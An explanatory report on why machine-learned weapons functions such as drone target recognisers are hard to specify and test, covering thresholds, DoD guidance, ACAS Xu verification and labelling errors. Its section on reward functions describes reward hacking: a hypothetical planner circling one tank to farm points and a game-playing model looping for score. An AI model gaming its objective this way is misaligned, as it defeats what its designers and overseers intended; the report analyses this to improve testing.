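# Specification and test oracle problems in machine-learned weapons functions

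## How weapons are tested against written requirements

A machine-learned function is a part of a weapon whose behaviour comes from data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The usual example is target recognition software, which detects objects in camera, radar or infrared data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "truck". Armed forces accept or reject a weapon by comparing its behaviour with a list of written requirements. Engineers developed this procedure for fuses, engines and hand-written code, and it mostly works for those, but it suits learned functions badly. Nobody can write down completely which images show a tank, which is the specification problem. Testers also don't always have a trustworthy way to tell whether a given answer was right, which is the test oracle problem.

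### From a need to a verdict

In a fictional example, soldiers want an armed drone that searches an area for tanks. They might say that it should find the tanks and leave civilian traffic alone. Nobody can test the drone against that sentence, because it sets no minimum share of tanks the drone has to find and no limit on mistakes about civilian traffic.

The staff who write requirements express them as numbers. For example, a drone must recognise at least 90% of tanks and may name at most 1% of civilian vehicles as tanks. The second figure is a limit on the false identification rate, the share of non-targets that the system names as targets. Both requirements must also specify the drone's height, the light, the weather, and how much of a tank has to be in view before a failure to recognise it counts as a miss. Recognising 90% of tanks at noon in a bare field is far easier than doing so in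 rain at the edge of a wood, so buyer and contractor have good reason to argue over the conditions as hard as over the percentages.

Next comes a test event. Suppose the test team takes the drone to a range and flies it past tanks 200 times and past civilian vehicles 1,000 times. The team parked the vehicles itself, so it has the ground truth, meaning the answer it treats as correct for each pass. The drone names 184 of the 200 tanks, which is 92%, and it names 7 of the 1,000 civilian vehicles as tanks, which is 0.7%. Both figures are on the right side of their thresholds and the drone passes. With 13 civilian vehicles named as tanks the rate would have been 1.3%, and the drone would have failed however good it was at finding tanks. (Whether 200 passes are enough to trust the 92% is a statistical matter, and the answer is less comfortable than the verdict makes it look.)

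### Verification, validation and two kinds of testing

Engineers use the term "verification" for checking whether a product meets its written requirements. Validation checks whether a product that meets those requirements also does the job its users need done.

The drone could pass one requirement and fail the other. In an area with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, a drone that exactly meets both thresholds would identify 9 of the tanks and also report 10 civilian vehicles as tanks. More than half of its tank reports would then be wrong. Most commanders would reject the drone even though it met its requirements. The testing was correct, but the 1% limit was too high for a busy road.

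Armed forces also divide testing by when it happens and who does it. Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. The engineers and government test teams test components on benches, in simulations and on instrumented ranges, mainly to find faults and measure performance. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, often against a mock enemy who hides and deceives. This is meant to catch gaps in performance that laboratory tests miss. For example, a recognition model might do very well on stored images but noticeably worse when a tired crew launches the drone into dust.

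### Traceability, and where it breaks

Engineers establish traceability by numbering each requirement and recording which part of the design carries it out, which lines of code implement it and which test checks it. Anyone can then follow these links in either direction to find requirements that lack a test and code that has no requirement behind it. Engineers should question why such code is in the weapon.

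A simple rule shows why the record is useful. Suppose the drone's warhead must not arm until the drone has flown 300 metres from its launch point. A programmer writes one comparison: if the distance is at least 300 metres, allow arming. The test team tries 299, 300 and 301 metres, and a few unusual cases such as a lost position signal. The team does not need to test 120 or 250 metres, because reading the code shows that every distance below 300 takes the same path, so a few tests can replace thousands. If a test fails, an engineer uses the record to find the faulty line, corrects it and repeats the tests for every requirement that line affects.

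For the 90% requirement, the chain runs from the requirement to a file that holds the trained model, and then to the flight test. The file contains a very long list of numbers. No line in it deals with turrets or tracks, and if the drone mistakes a combine harvester for a tank, no engineer can point to the number that is wrong. The chain still looks complete on paper, but testers can no longer use its middle link to reason from the cases they tried to the cases they didn't.

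The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, treats AI whose rules people wrote by hand as "just software". This includes expert systems, search techniques and grammar checkers. Testers can apply standard software tests to these systems and infer the behaviour of the whole system from the behaviour of its components in the usual way. These methods don't guarantee safety, since hand-written weapons software has failed badly too. Machine learning is the kind of AI for which the department thinks testers may have to change their plans.

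### How a recognition model learns

To build the drone's model, developers start with a large collection of images in which people have labelled each object. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them, according to the Department of Defense. At first the weights are more or less random, and so are the model's answers. A training program feeds in an image, compares the model's output with the label, and nudges every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a great many times. Engineers call this supervised learning because each training image comes with its correct answer.

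The model is never given a definition of a tank. In training, it learns whatever patterns separate the labelled tanks from everything else in the collection. Those patterns may include turrets, and may also include sand if most of the tanks in the images stood in a desert.

A model can do well on images it has already seen, so testers need new ones. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, separates four sets of data. Developers fit the weights on a training set and adjust the settings of the training process on a validation set ("validation" here has little to do with the sense used above). Developers and testers share a test set for measuring the finished model. Testers keep a separate, independent test set to themselves so that developers cannot fit the model to it. This set has no items in common with the other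 three and includes examples unlike the training data.

For each object, the trained model produces a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the drone reports a tank only when the score reaches a confidence threshold that a person has chosen. Among objects that score 0.8, the share that are tanks may be well above or below 80%, depending on the model and the mix of vehicles in the area, so the score isn't a reliable estimate of probability. Raising the threshold generally reduces false alarms but causes the drone to miss more tanks. The figures below are invented to illustrate this general pattern.

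| Confidence threshold | Tanks recognised (of 200) | Civilian vehicles named as tanks (of 1,000) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 194 (97%) | 31 (3.1%) | Fails on civilian vehicles |
| 0.70 | 188 (94%) | 14 (1.4%) | Fails on civilian vehicles |
| 0.80 | 184 (92%) | 7 (0.7%) | Passes both |
| 0.90 | 171 (85.5%) | 2 (0.2%) | Fails on tanks |

All four rows use the same model. If an operator lowered the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 after the test, perhaps because the drone kept missing tanks, the weapon would fail its requirements even though the model's weights were unchanged. The threshold is therefore as much a part of the configuration the team tested as the model is.

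Most of this assumes that the model is frozen, which means that its weights don't change after training until someone installs a new version. Some models keep learning in use, so a drone can behave differently from when it passed its tests. For such systems, the Department of Defense tells test teams to allow for performance that varies over time, and to look at worst-case as well as average behaviour when they repeat earlier tests. The fictional drone has a frozen model, which makes it easier to test.

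### Five difficulties for testers

A frozen model is still hard to test. The Department of Defense guidebook lists five recurring difficulties: unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input, the complexity and opacity of some models, the high dimensionality of their parameter spaces, and a complex dependence on training data.

Unpredictability matters because a weapon can perform well on average and still fail badly in some conditions. The drone that recognised 184 of 200 tanks may have missed the other 16 evenly across the test. Or it may have recognised all 180 tanks it passed in daylight and only 4 of the 20 it passed at dusk. Its overall score would still be 92%, but it would be close to useless at dusk. A careful team would spot this pattern because it would have recorded the time of each pass, but it would have more trouble finding a weakness tied to a condition nobody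 thought to record. The department warns that the errors of many learned systems follow no predictable statistical distribution, and it wants teams to measure average and worst-case performance separately and to search deliberately for the bad cases.

Failures are harder to find when a slight change in the image can flip the model's answer. No team can recreate an image exactly on a real range, because a cloud moves or the drone comes in half a metre lower, so a failure may not recur when the team looks for it. Physical weapons also have abrupt changes in behaviour. The guidebook's example is aircraft and shells near the speed of sound, where testers can use physics to predict the change. For most learned models, no theory predicts where the abrupt changes are, and they can occur in the middle of the normal range of use as well as at its edges. Test plans that sample a few conditions and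 interpolate between them will then make the system look more predictable than it is. Three distances were enough to test the arming rule because its behaviour could not change unexpectedly between them.

Opacity means that testers can't tell how a model will behave by reading its file of weights. High dimensionality refers partly to the number of weights and partly to the number of situations to test. Ten distances, eight viewing angles, six kinds of weather, five backgrounds, four kinds of camouflage and twelve times of day make 115,200 combinations, and the team made 1,200 passes. Conventional weapons also face long lists of conditions, but their testers can usually rely on a sample because behaviour changes smoothly from one condition to the next. Testers can't assume this of a learned model.

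Unlike the arming rule, the model depends on training data. If that data included no tanks under snow, an engineer who inspected only the finished model would be unlikely to notice the gap, so testers have to examine the data too.

The list reflects a consensus among test specialists, not a measurement, and its items don't apply equally to every model. A small decision tree, for example, is fairly easy to read. Still, the department concludes that these difficulties weaken a test team's ability to generalise from the particular tests it ran, which is a serious problem for anybody who relies on a pass or fail verdict.

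### AI, autonomy and Directive 3000.09

In the guidebook's terms, autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one means of carrying out the task, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A ship's defensive gun can fire at incoming missiles by fixed rules, without machine learning. A learned model can mark possible tanks on a screen for an analyst who makes every decision. The fictional drone has two modes, which share the same model, threshold and error rates. In one, the drone shows each find to an operator, who decides whether to attack and so has a chance to catch an error. In the other, it attacks without that check.

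Michael Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) gives the usual American definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the rules for such weapons. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz corrects the common belief that it requires a human in the loop for every attack.

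Those rules are due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that introduced annual reviews and gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 2023 version was still the latest during the summer, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and anyone who relies on its wording should check whether it has since been replaced. The definitions are also in dispute. In late July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating them rather than starting again.

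Under the 2023 text, most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for the risk to non-targets and that there are adequate plans for verification, validation and testing under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering, and the reviewers check whether the testing was adequate and complete. A later version must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those approved. The exemptions are chiefly for supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. A drone that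 searches for tanks is not exempt, even if it has a mode in which the operator decides.

The testing is supposed to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an adapting enemy, stays within the time and area its commander intended, and is robust enough to keep failures few and limited. The policy does not quantify "sufficient" and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so numbers like the drone's 90% and 1% have to come from outside it. DefenseScoop notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are in practice.

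The Department of Defense makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI elements, the matching duty is to write testable requirements for carrying out the department's ethical principles on AI, which are a much looser standard to test against. The drone's ability to tell a tank from a truck falls under this looser standard, while its arming rule is a non-AI element.

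## Why target recognition lacks a precise specification

The fictional drone's arming rule has a specification, but its tank recogniser does not. A specification states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, and it must do so without referring to the system. "Allow arming at 300 metres or more, and never below" is a specification, since anyone can work out the right answer for 299 metres without the drone. "Report a tank whenever the model's score exceeds 0.80" is not, because the score comes from the model, and a terrible model would satisfy the statement as easily as a good one.

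*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) calls a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for each legal input. A partial specification allows more than one output for some inputs. The arming rule is complete. "Never report a tank on open sea" is partial, because it doesn't determine the correct output for any image of land.

### The argument and its origin in car safety

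The argument that recognisers escape ordinary testing has three premises:

1. To test a function against requirements, testers need a specification of it.
2. Nobody can write "is a tank" as a rule over the pixels of an image.
3. Developers use labelled examples in place of the rule, and examples are not a specification.

If all three hold, testers cannot check whether a recogniser conforms to its specification, because it has none.

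The argument comes from car safety, where Spanfelner and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that it may be impossible to completely specify functions that perceive a car's surroundings. Pedestrians are the usual example. Everyone can recognise one, but nobody has a complete written rule for doing so. This is a problem for ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, which assumes that engineers specify each component completely and check each stage of the design against the one before.

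Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the standard depends on that assumption by judging which of its verification and testing methods would still apply in two situations. They gave highly recommended methods double weight.

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
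| A specification, but engineers cannot read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

These are two engineers' judgements about a standard for cars, and they don't measure how many faults each method finds. But they suggest that the first premise is too strong, since about half of the testing methods can still be used without a specification. They also suggest that opacity matters less to testers than people often assume, because testers can do nearly all their usual work on a function they can't read if they know what it is supposed to do. A neural network that recognises tanks is opaque and also lacks a precise specification, and the table doesn't cover that combination.

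### Trying to write the rule

Salay and Czarnecki tried to specify what counts as a pedestrian. Anything standing upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is a pedestrian in nearly all cases, but this rule excludes people in wheelchairs. Nearly all pedestrians are under eight feet tall, but so are dogs and postboxes.

Tanks are also hard to specify. The rule "tracks, a turret and a long gun" also fits a self-propelled howitzer, and it excludes a tank whose tracks are hidden behind a wall. The rule also uses words such as "turret", which must themselves be defined in terms of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Engineers can reduce it by having a program fit a wire-frame model of the object to the image, but they still have to train such models partly from examples.

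An army could list every type of tank, which would settle most arguments about vehicles, but the list would not precisely specify how to recognize a tank in an image. From far enough away, an inflatable decoy and a real tank can give a drone the same image, and no rule over pixels can then give the right answer for both.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing an easier requirement. Salay and Czarnecki propose that engineers ask, before using machine learning, whether they could specify the function completely and program it instead. They could not do this for "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they could for "detect obstacles within 10 metres", using radar, laser sensors and ordinary signal processing. A car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for every pedestrian, so the easier requirement covers the harder one unless the car cannot avoid hitting one of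 two obstacles and has to distinguish the person from the other obstacle.

A drone that hunts tanks always has to distinguish them from other objects. Simpler rules wouldn't work, because attacking every vehicle would break the law of war and a drone that never attacked would be safe but useless. Designers can still program part of the distinction as a fixed rule. If no enemy tank is shorter than five metres, the drone can measure each object and hold fire on anything shorter, regardless of the model's output. Testers could check that rule much as they check the arming rule. It would protect motorbikes and most family cars, but not buses, which are usually longer than five metres.

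### Examples in place of a rule

Salay and Czarnecki support the third premise by arguing that a specification covers every possible input, perhaps infinitely many, while a training set covers only the inputs it contains. Those inputs are not guaranteed to be representative, and they often include few dangerous situations. A separate test set is also finite, and it depends on the quality of its labels.

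The proposed remedy is to replace the missing specification with the strongest partial specification engineers can write, along with requirements for the data, so that reviewers can judge whether the examples cover the conditions of use. This is a sensible compromise, but judging whether coverage is adequate is a matter of opinion, unlike checking a figure such as 300 metres.

So the conclusion needs narrowing. Testers cannot check a tank recogniser against a complete specification, but they can check it against partial ones.

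### Are error rates a specification?

The drone's 90% and 1% thresholds are a specification in one sense, because anyone can state them without mentioning the model and a contractor can fail to meet them. But they apply to a whole collection of images and don't define the right answer for any single image. They also don't restrict which mistakes the drone makes. If it identifies ten of 1,000 civilian vehicles as tanks, the error rate is 1% whether those ten are assorted vans or all ten of the district's school buses.

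A commander also can't judge from the rates alone how far to trust a report, because that depends on the traffic. The drone that exactly met both thresholds was wrong in 10 of its 19 reports on a busy road, and its share of wrong reports is much lower or higher in other traffic.

| Tanks present | Civilian vehicles present | Tanks named | Civilian vehicles named as tanks | Share of reports that are right |
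|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The drone meets its requirements in every row. To make 90% of its reports right in the middle row, the buyer would have to cut the limit on civilian vehicles wrongly reported as targets from 1% to 0.1%, and in the bottom row to 0.01%. If the buyer instead required 90% of reports to be right, the same drone would pass on an empty road and fail near a town. Armed forces need rates, and rates can be tested. But they specify average behaviour for a stated mix of objects, so a requirement that omits the mix is incomplete.

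### Human gunners and "as good as a human"

Armies have never had an exact rule for how human gunners should identify a target by its appearance either. They teach recruits to recognise vehicles, test the recruits, watch them on exercises and then let them fire. This practice is probably the best objection to the whole argument, because it shows that an army can reasonably accept a recogniser that has no specification.

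An exam score is useful evidence about a gunner because instructors already know a great deal about people. They know that gunners make more mistakes when they are tired, frightened or looking into the sun, and that someone who recognises a tank at noon will not normally take it for a combine harvester when a cloud changes the light. A learned model can make that kind of mistake, so the same score is weaker evidence about a model. A model's blind spot is also shared by every drone with the same weights, while a gunner's affects only one crew.

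Requiring the drone to be as good as a human still leaves the specification imprecise. The Department of Defense guidebook advises test teams to be wary of requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans". Such a requirement leaves open whether the standard is the best human or the average one, and whether it concerns peak performance, average performance or the risk of performing badly. Human baselines are especially variable for the tasks that people want to hand to AI, and a model's sensitivity to small changes makes the comparison harder.

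In a hypothetical test, five gunners look at the same 200 tanks and recognise 97%, 94%, 92%, 88% and 79% of them. The drone recognises 92%, which is better than the average gunner (90%), equal to the median and worse than the best. If it also recognises only 4 of the 20 tanks seen at dusk, where the weakest gunner recognises 11, it is much more likely than any of the gunners to fail badly. The buyer and the contractor could disagree about whether the drone is "as good as a human" and both claim to be right.

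Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, made the idea exact by comparing how much image damage people and models can tolerate. They degraded photographs, with and without cars, in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. A formula based on perceived image quality scored each altered image for visual change, from 0 for no visible harm towards 1 for severe harm. About 2,000 people then saw images for a fifth of a second each and answered "car" or "not car". For each kind of damage, the researchers looked for the score at which human performance dropped significantly, which was 0.84 for frost.

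A model must therefore be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals, provided the changes stay within the range that people tolerate. Testers can check this only if they know the right answers. The model must also keep giving the same answer within a similar range, which testers can check without knowing whether that answer is right.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. The best model on noisy images fell short on accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. The worst shortfall was 8 points, for a different model on low-resolution images with altered contrast. A few models appeared to meet the second requirement for particular kinds of image damage, but not with 95% confidence.

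The method turns a slogan into a requirement that contractors can be held to, but it covers less than the slogan does. It tests whether performance survives damage to the image, so a recogniser can pass if it is equally inaccurate before and after. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model gets one image in three right both times and meets the accuracy requirement. The limits also apply to only one task and one kind of image. For frost, the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when Hu and colleagues switched to low-resolution pictures. An army would have to repeat the experiment with its own sensors and trained observers. Even then, the method wouldn't help with targets that people can't see, and one use of military AI is to find camouflaged targets that people miss.

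### ACAS Xu, a learned function with a specification

Some learned functions do have a specification. ACAS Xu helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It uses seven quantities, including the distance to the other aircraft, both aircraft's speeds and the previous advice, to advise one of five actions: carry on ("clear of conflict"), or turn left or right, gently or sharply. Its designers worked out the best action for a huge number of situations and stored the results in a table.

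The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for existing aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training neural networks to imitate the table, and reports that they performed as well as it did in simulation. A set of 45 small networks needs less than 3 megabytes. Because the table existed before the networks, engineers can look up what a network should do and compare that with what it does.

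That comparison covers only the situations in the table, and the networks also give advice for everything in between. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore wrote down ten properties that the networks should have and built a program to search for violations. Each network has 300 units that output either zero or the sum they receive, whichever is larger. Every unit is therefore in one of two simple states, and once the program knows all the states, it has only linear equations to solve. Trying every combination would mean up to 2 to the power of 300 cases, so the program splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. If it finds no violation after a complete search, the property holds for every input in the stated range. Engineers had earlier run 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not establish that. (The program used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs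 fell slightly short of a mathematical guarantee.)

The results were mixed in an instructive way:

- Two properties said that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, under stated conditions. Both held for all 42 networks checked.
- Another property held for 41 networks, but the program ran out of time on 4 more.
- One network broke a property about consistent advice and disagreed with the original table. The team planned to retrain it.
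- The program found violations of one property in 35 networks, and people later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The fault was in the written property.

ACAS Xu shows that machine learning alone does not cause the specification problem. Its inputs are named, measured quantities, so an engineer can write "near and approaching from the left" as ranges of numbers, whereas no range of pixel values means "tank, half hidden by a hedge". Later verification programs can handle other kinds of network, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to the convolutional networks common in image recognition, but someone still has to write the property these programs check.

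### Reward functions can specify the wrong thing

Some learned functions are trained by reinforcement learning rather than from labels. The model makes a series of choices, and a formula called a reward function scores the results. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers write the reward function in advance and it is exact, so it looks like the specification that recognisers lack.

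Suppose the drone's designers train a route planner in simulation and award 10 points for every correct report of a tank. A planner that searches the whole area finds six tanks and earns 60 points. Another finds one tank, circles it twelve times, reports it on each pass and earns 120. Training will favour the second planner. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a model earns a high score through behaviour its designers did not want. OpenAI saw a case in 2016, when a model playing a boat-racing game circled repeatedly, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race.

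The circling planner does exactly what the formula rewards, so it would pass verification against the formula but fail validation. Its designers could count each tank only once, but they would then need to look for other loopholes. For example, a planner with no penalty for missed tanks might learn to skip woodland, where tanks are hard to find. Testers of a reinforcement learning system have a written objective, but they still have to check whether it is the right one. For this reason, the Department of Defense guidebook suggests that buyers may want contractual access to information about how a developer chose the objective and whether it captures what the mission needs.

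### Language models in targeting software

General-purpose language models are harder to specify than recognisers or planners because the user sets the task in a prompt. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) contrasts the Pentagon's older AI systems, which do one task and stay fixed, with models that do many tasks and keep changing. It reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

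An analyst might ask a target recognition model which buildings in a district could be command posts, or ask it for the ten most important command posts there. Both questions draw on the same data, but a good answer to one would be a bad answer to the other. Officers can also disagree about which posts are most important, so there may be no single correct ranking. A developer writing the model's requirements cannot know which question an analyst will ask.

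A test team can make the system somewhat easier to specify by fixing the wording of the prompt, the model version and the data format, and testing the combination as a single function. It could write partial specifications for that function, such as a rule that every proposed target must come with a citation to an intelligence report that exists. The results would not apply when analysts write their own questions, and the team would have to repeat the tests for each new model.

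The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release and establishes a board that can waive testing rules not required by statute. Kane and Chaudhry support much of the effort to remove old barriers, but they argue that the department hasn't built enough capacity to evaluate what it deploys. They also worry that operators will defer too readily to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. Human review could catch many errors, but at that pace, its success depends on how much time each reviewer has.

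### What the GAO survey found about requirements

Sometimes a requirement is missing because nobody wrote it, though somebody could have. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI use each. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, lists automatic target recognition among those uses. Eisner (2026) noted in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that at least one project dealt with camouflage.

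EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four of the ten respondents told GAO that no requirements for their chosen use matched the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets, its broad principles for making AI safe and trustworthy. It also reports that four respondents said their offices had not identified operational risks, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.

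The four systems may still have had other requirements, since a recogniser could have a strict accuracy threshold but no requirement that matches the tenets. GAO warned that its sample cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026. Most of the answers date from the summer of 2025, so some projects may have improved since.

Salay and Czarnecki's remedy is to write requirements for the data, but a buyer who can't see the training data can't check it against a requirement. The Air Force told GAO that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that in some other federal purchases, companies introduced AI to agencies that had no specific AI requirements.

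## The test oracle: how a tester knows the right answer

When the test team counted 184 of 200 tanks recognised, it knew the right answer for every pass because it had parked the vehicles itself. In software engineering, a "test oracle" is whatever lets a tester decide whether an output is right. The range officer's list of which vehicle stood where is an oracle. A formula, a trusted older program, or a person looking at a picture can also be one.

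*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of what testers did and how the system responded, and returns true if the behaviour was acceptable and false if it wasn't. It may have no verdict on some tests. The paper compares real oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right but that nobody can know except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Weapons testers use "ground truth" more loosely, and what they call ground truth can be wrong. If an officer logs a truck as a tank, for example, an oracle based on that log is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts the wrong report "tank" and rejects the right report "truck".

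### Oracles and specifications come apart

The arming rule is a specification that also works as an oracle. Other specifications don't help a tester much. The requirement "Report each tank's position to within five metres" is exact, but a team flying over a forest can't apply it unless someone has surveyed the tanks' positions.

The range officer, by contrast, can judge all 1,200 reports but could not write a rule for telling from the pixels whether an image shows a tank. A team can therefore test without a specification, but it can only judge scenes for which somebody knows the answer.

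### Weyuker's non-testable programs

The term "test oracle" dates from a 1978 paper by William Howden. Four years later, in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, Elaine Weyuker objected that people who wrote about testing assumed testers had one. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if finding the right output is possible in theory but too hard in practice. Many such programs are written to find an answer that nobody has, and Weyuker points out, in a passage quoted by Barr and colleagues, that there would be no need to write them if the answer were already known. Others produce more output than anyone could check. A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still recognise an absurd one, such as a weather forecast of 400 degrees.

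The drone's recogniser is non-testable in combat, in Weyuker's first sense, because the army uses it to find out where the tanks are, but the same recogniser with the same weights is testable on the range, where the testers already know.

### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the verdict on a test comes from. The drone examples are this report's own.

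| Kind of oracle | Source of the verdict | Example for the drone | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal specification | Checking the arming rule at 299 and 300 metres | 317 |
| Derived | Other evidence, such as documents or an earlier version | Comparing a new model's answers with the old model's | 245 |
| Implicit | General knowledge that some behaviour is nearly always wrong | Noticing that the software has crashed | 76 |
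| Human | A person, because no automatic oracle is available | An analyst looks at the image and says "truck" | 56 |

For target recognition, specified oracles catch only a few blunders, such as a tank reported on open sea, and a crash detector won't notice when a truck is labeled a tank. Derived oracles let testers run some tests without knowing the right answer, but they don't supply it. People have to do most of the checking, and they are expensive and make mistakes. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* notes that a tester can pass a program that did something wrong or fail one that behaved properly, so it treats an oracle as a fallible aid to the tester's decision.

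### What machine learning adds

The oracle problem is older than machine learning, and plenty of hand-written software has it. The drone's frozen model could give the same answer to the same image every time, and a tester would still have to find out whether the object was a tank. Varying outputs therefore can't be the main difference between learned systems and hand-written software, although Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) argue in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that learned systems make the problem harder because they can give different outputs for the same input.

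*Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* (Liem and Panichella, 2020) offers a better explanation. Programmers can write ordinary software first and have someone independent supply the right answers afterwards, but developers can't build a supervised model until people have labelled the training images. They usually split one labelled collection into training and test images, so a mistake in the labelling instructions affects both the model and the labels used to test it. Even the separate test set that the Department of Defense requires can contain the same mistake if its labellers follow the same instructions.

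Testers also have known answers only for the images in the collection. Every image there has a label, so there seems to be no oracle problem until a new image arrives. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) states that in machine learning "the data is considered the oracle", but the data may misrepresent the task. The Department of Defense guidebook assumes that each input in supervised learning has a known correct output. This is true of a labelled collection, but not of the images a drone will record when it flies over a road next month.

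### Three sources of ground truth for the drone

The most trustworthy source of right answers is a range with instrumented vehicles. The team fits each vehicle with a satellite positioning logger and matches the log to the drone's video. This takes vehicles, crews, aircraft and range time, and the team may be unable to obtain the enemy's newest tank. Labelling mistakes are probably rare. If the logger's clock is two seconds out, though, a truck moving at 15 metres per second is 30 metres from where the log puts it, and its label may land on the vehicle behind. The log also includes vehicles the camera could not see, so a tank hidden behind a barn can count as a miss.

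People can instead label existing images, which is much cheaper and covers places where no army could hold a test. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found that crowd workers spent about 5 seconds checking an image's label and experts about 67. At those speeds, 100,000 images would take crowd workers roughly 140 hours and experts roughly 1,860. But labellers see only the picture, so they may label an inflatable decoy as a tank. The test would then score the same mistake by a drone as correct.

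Combat footage is the most realistic source of test data, and the drone records it anyway. But it is hard to confirm what the footage shows, since somebody may have to reach a wreck in enemy territory before anyone tows it away. The confirmed cases are also a skewed sample. Troops are more likely to inspect what the drone attacked than what it ignored, so the army may learn of some false alarms and hardly any misses. For a person in the footage, the right answer may depend on legal status, which testers often can't determine from an image.

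When nobody can visit the site, an analyst has to label the footage, perhaps with the drone's "tank" box already drawn on it. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured how a suggested answer affects labellers. For kitchen objects, it raised the suggested class's share of the votes by about 17 percentage points. In KITTI, a collection of driving images, they found little or no such bias. An army would have to test whether its own analysts show this bias.

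### How well people label overhead images

Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, asked 24 students to find small solar panels in aerial images with 15-centimetre pixels. In every set-up, the students missed more panels than they marked where none existed, and they did worse where panels were sparse. Six of them had worked on annotation projects for an average of 22 months, but this experience made no significant difference. Tanks are usually sparse too. If labellers miss a tank and the drone finds it, the test counts the correct detection as a false alarm.

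*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, of building damage after disasters. It followed 74,128 building labels from 187 people as one reviewer and then a committee checked them.

| Source of image | Approximate pixel size | First labels the committee changed | Labels it changed after one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 3 cm | Not recorded | 6.9% |
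| Crewed aircraft | 15 cm | 25.3% | 14.1% |
| Satellite | 30 cm | 37.0% | 20.9% |

Where the reviewers and the committee disagreed, it was mostly because the reviewers had left a label alone that the committee later changed. All but eight of the labellers were school pupils with about seven minutes of instruction, and grading damage is harder than telling a tank from a car. The sources also differed in their labellers and disasters, so pixel size may not explain the whole pattern. The committee also worked from images, and nobody visited the buildings to check who was right, so the figures measure only disagreement.

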